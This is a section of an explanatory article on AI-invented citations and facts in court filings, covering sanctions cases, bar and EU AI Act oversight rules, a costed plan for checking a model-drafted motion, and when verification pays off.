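### What courts and regulators require

Lawyers already have a duty to check, and courts punish those who don't. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually citations. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

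Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed, and an entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was sanctioned. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587, of which 116 had a professional sanction. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from these figures.

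Courts have refused to accept a chatbot's own output as a check on its answers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

In a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations personally. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the brief still cited 14 cases that did not exist, out of 60. After further false citations, the judge entered a default judgment in February 2026, so the client lost the case without a trial. In October, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The judge did not object to the use of AI, but held that submitting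 cases without reading them would have broken the rules in any event.

Invented facts can be as damaging as invented cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony, which checking case citations would not reveal. Judges make these mistakes too, even though their job requires careful reading. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case that a federal appeals court took away from a judge in October 2026. The judge's order, which a clerk had drafted with AI, cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people.

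Some legal rules and guidance now state a duty to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, covers all of a lawyer's work with generative AI. The law firm Joseph Hollander quotes its central warning, that relying on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate the duty of competence. The association's opinions are guidance, and each state enforces its own rules.

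The opinion also allows less verification for tools designed for legal work, particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on them. Another National Law Review article calls this guidance wrong, and sampling statistics support the criticism. A lawyer who has checked 50 of a tool's citations and found no errors can rule out only error rates above about 6%. A lawyer who has used the tool for a year without checking has even less evidence, because an invented case goes unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

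Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

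These duties don't apply yet. Under an amending law the European Union adopted in 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Awareness may be the weakest of the requirements, since the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output and still scored lower when the advice was wrong. The two-person rule is a stronger safeguard if the second person decides without seeing the first one's verdict.

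### A checking plan for one court filing

Suppose a model drafts a motion to dismiss a lawsuit. The draft cites 40 cases, makes 15 statements about the evidence and contains a few dates and sums. A lawyer costs $300 an hour and a paralegal $120.

| Part of the draft | Check | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | A lawyer outlines the argument from the case file before opening the draft, then compares the two | 2 hours | $600 |
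| Existence of the 40 cases | A paralegal looks up each one in a legal database | 2 hours | $240 |
| What the 40 cases hold | The lawyer reads the cited passage, then the draft's sentence about it, and checks for later rulings | 8 hours | $2,400 |
| Evidence | A paralegal finds each statement in the transcript or exhibit | 2 hours | $240 |
| Dates and sums | A paralegal works them out from the rules and records without seeing the draft's figures | 30 minutes | $60 |
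| Omissions | A second lawyer, who hasn't seen the first one's notes, lists the other side's best arguments and looks for contrary rulings | 3 hours | $900 |
| Total | | 17.5 hours | $4,440 |

To protect the review's independence, the first lawyer writes an outline before seeing the draft and reads each case before reading the draft's account of it. If the outline and the draft disagree on the main argument, a third lawyer should compare them without knowing which one came from the model.

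Nearly 60% of the money goes to checking the citations, which is reasonable because there are 40 of them. Even if each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. If the lawyer and paralegal catch 90% of the errors and a faulty filing costs the firm $50,000, their citation checks cost $2,640 and prevent an average loss of about $8,200. If errors cluster in a few filings, fewer filings will contain an error and the checks will save less.

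The firm should also decide in advance what to do when a check fails. One invented case is a reason to redo the research for that part of the argument, because even after the citation is deleted, the draft may still rely on a rule that no court has stated. Vaquill describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which lawyers removed fake citations but left the statements of law in place, and the court called it a coverup. The lawyer who signs the motion should keep a record of who checked each item and against which source, in case the court asks.

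### When checking costs more than the work

Many users object that checking uses up the time the model saved. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying its output.

A review is worth its price if it costs less than the average loss it prevents. If a $200 review of a contract clause prevents an average loss of $700, it is worth buying even when a model drafted the clause for a few cents. The price of the draft doesn't affect how much harm an error in it can do.

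The objection is right when a person could do the whole job in less time than checking would take. If a lawyer can write a short letter in 20 minutes but needs 30 minutes to verify a model's draft, the lawyer should write it. For the motion, suppose writing it without AI would take 30 hours, or $9,000. Checking the draft costs less than half of that, and a motion written by a person would need some of the same checks. A full comparison also has to weigh the errors that remain after checking against the mistakes people make in their own work.

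Checking takes less work when the model supplies something to check, such as the exact passage behind each claim. This may also make reviewers more careful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify. A firm could also use the model only for the parts of a job that are quick to check and leave the rest to its staff.

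Properly checking a diagnosis or a legal strategy can mean redoing the analysis, in which case the model saves no time. It may still be worth using as a second opinion after the expert has formed their own. *AI Consilium* summarizes a randomized trial of patient-care decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.
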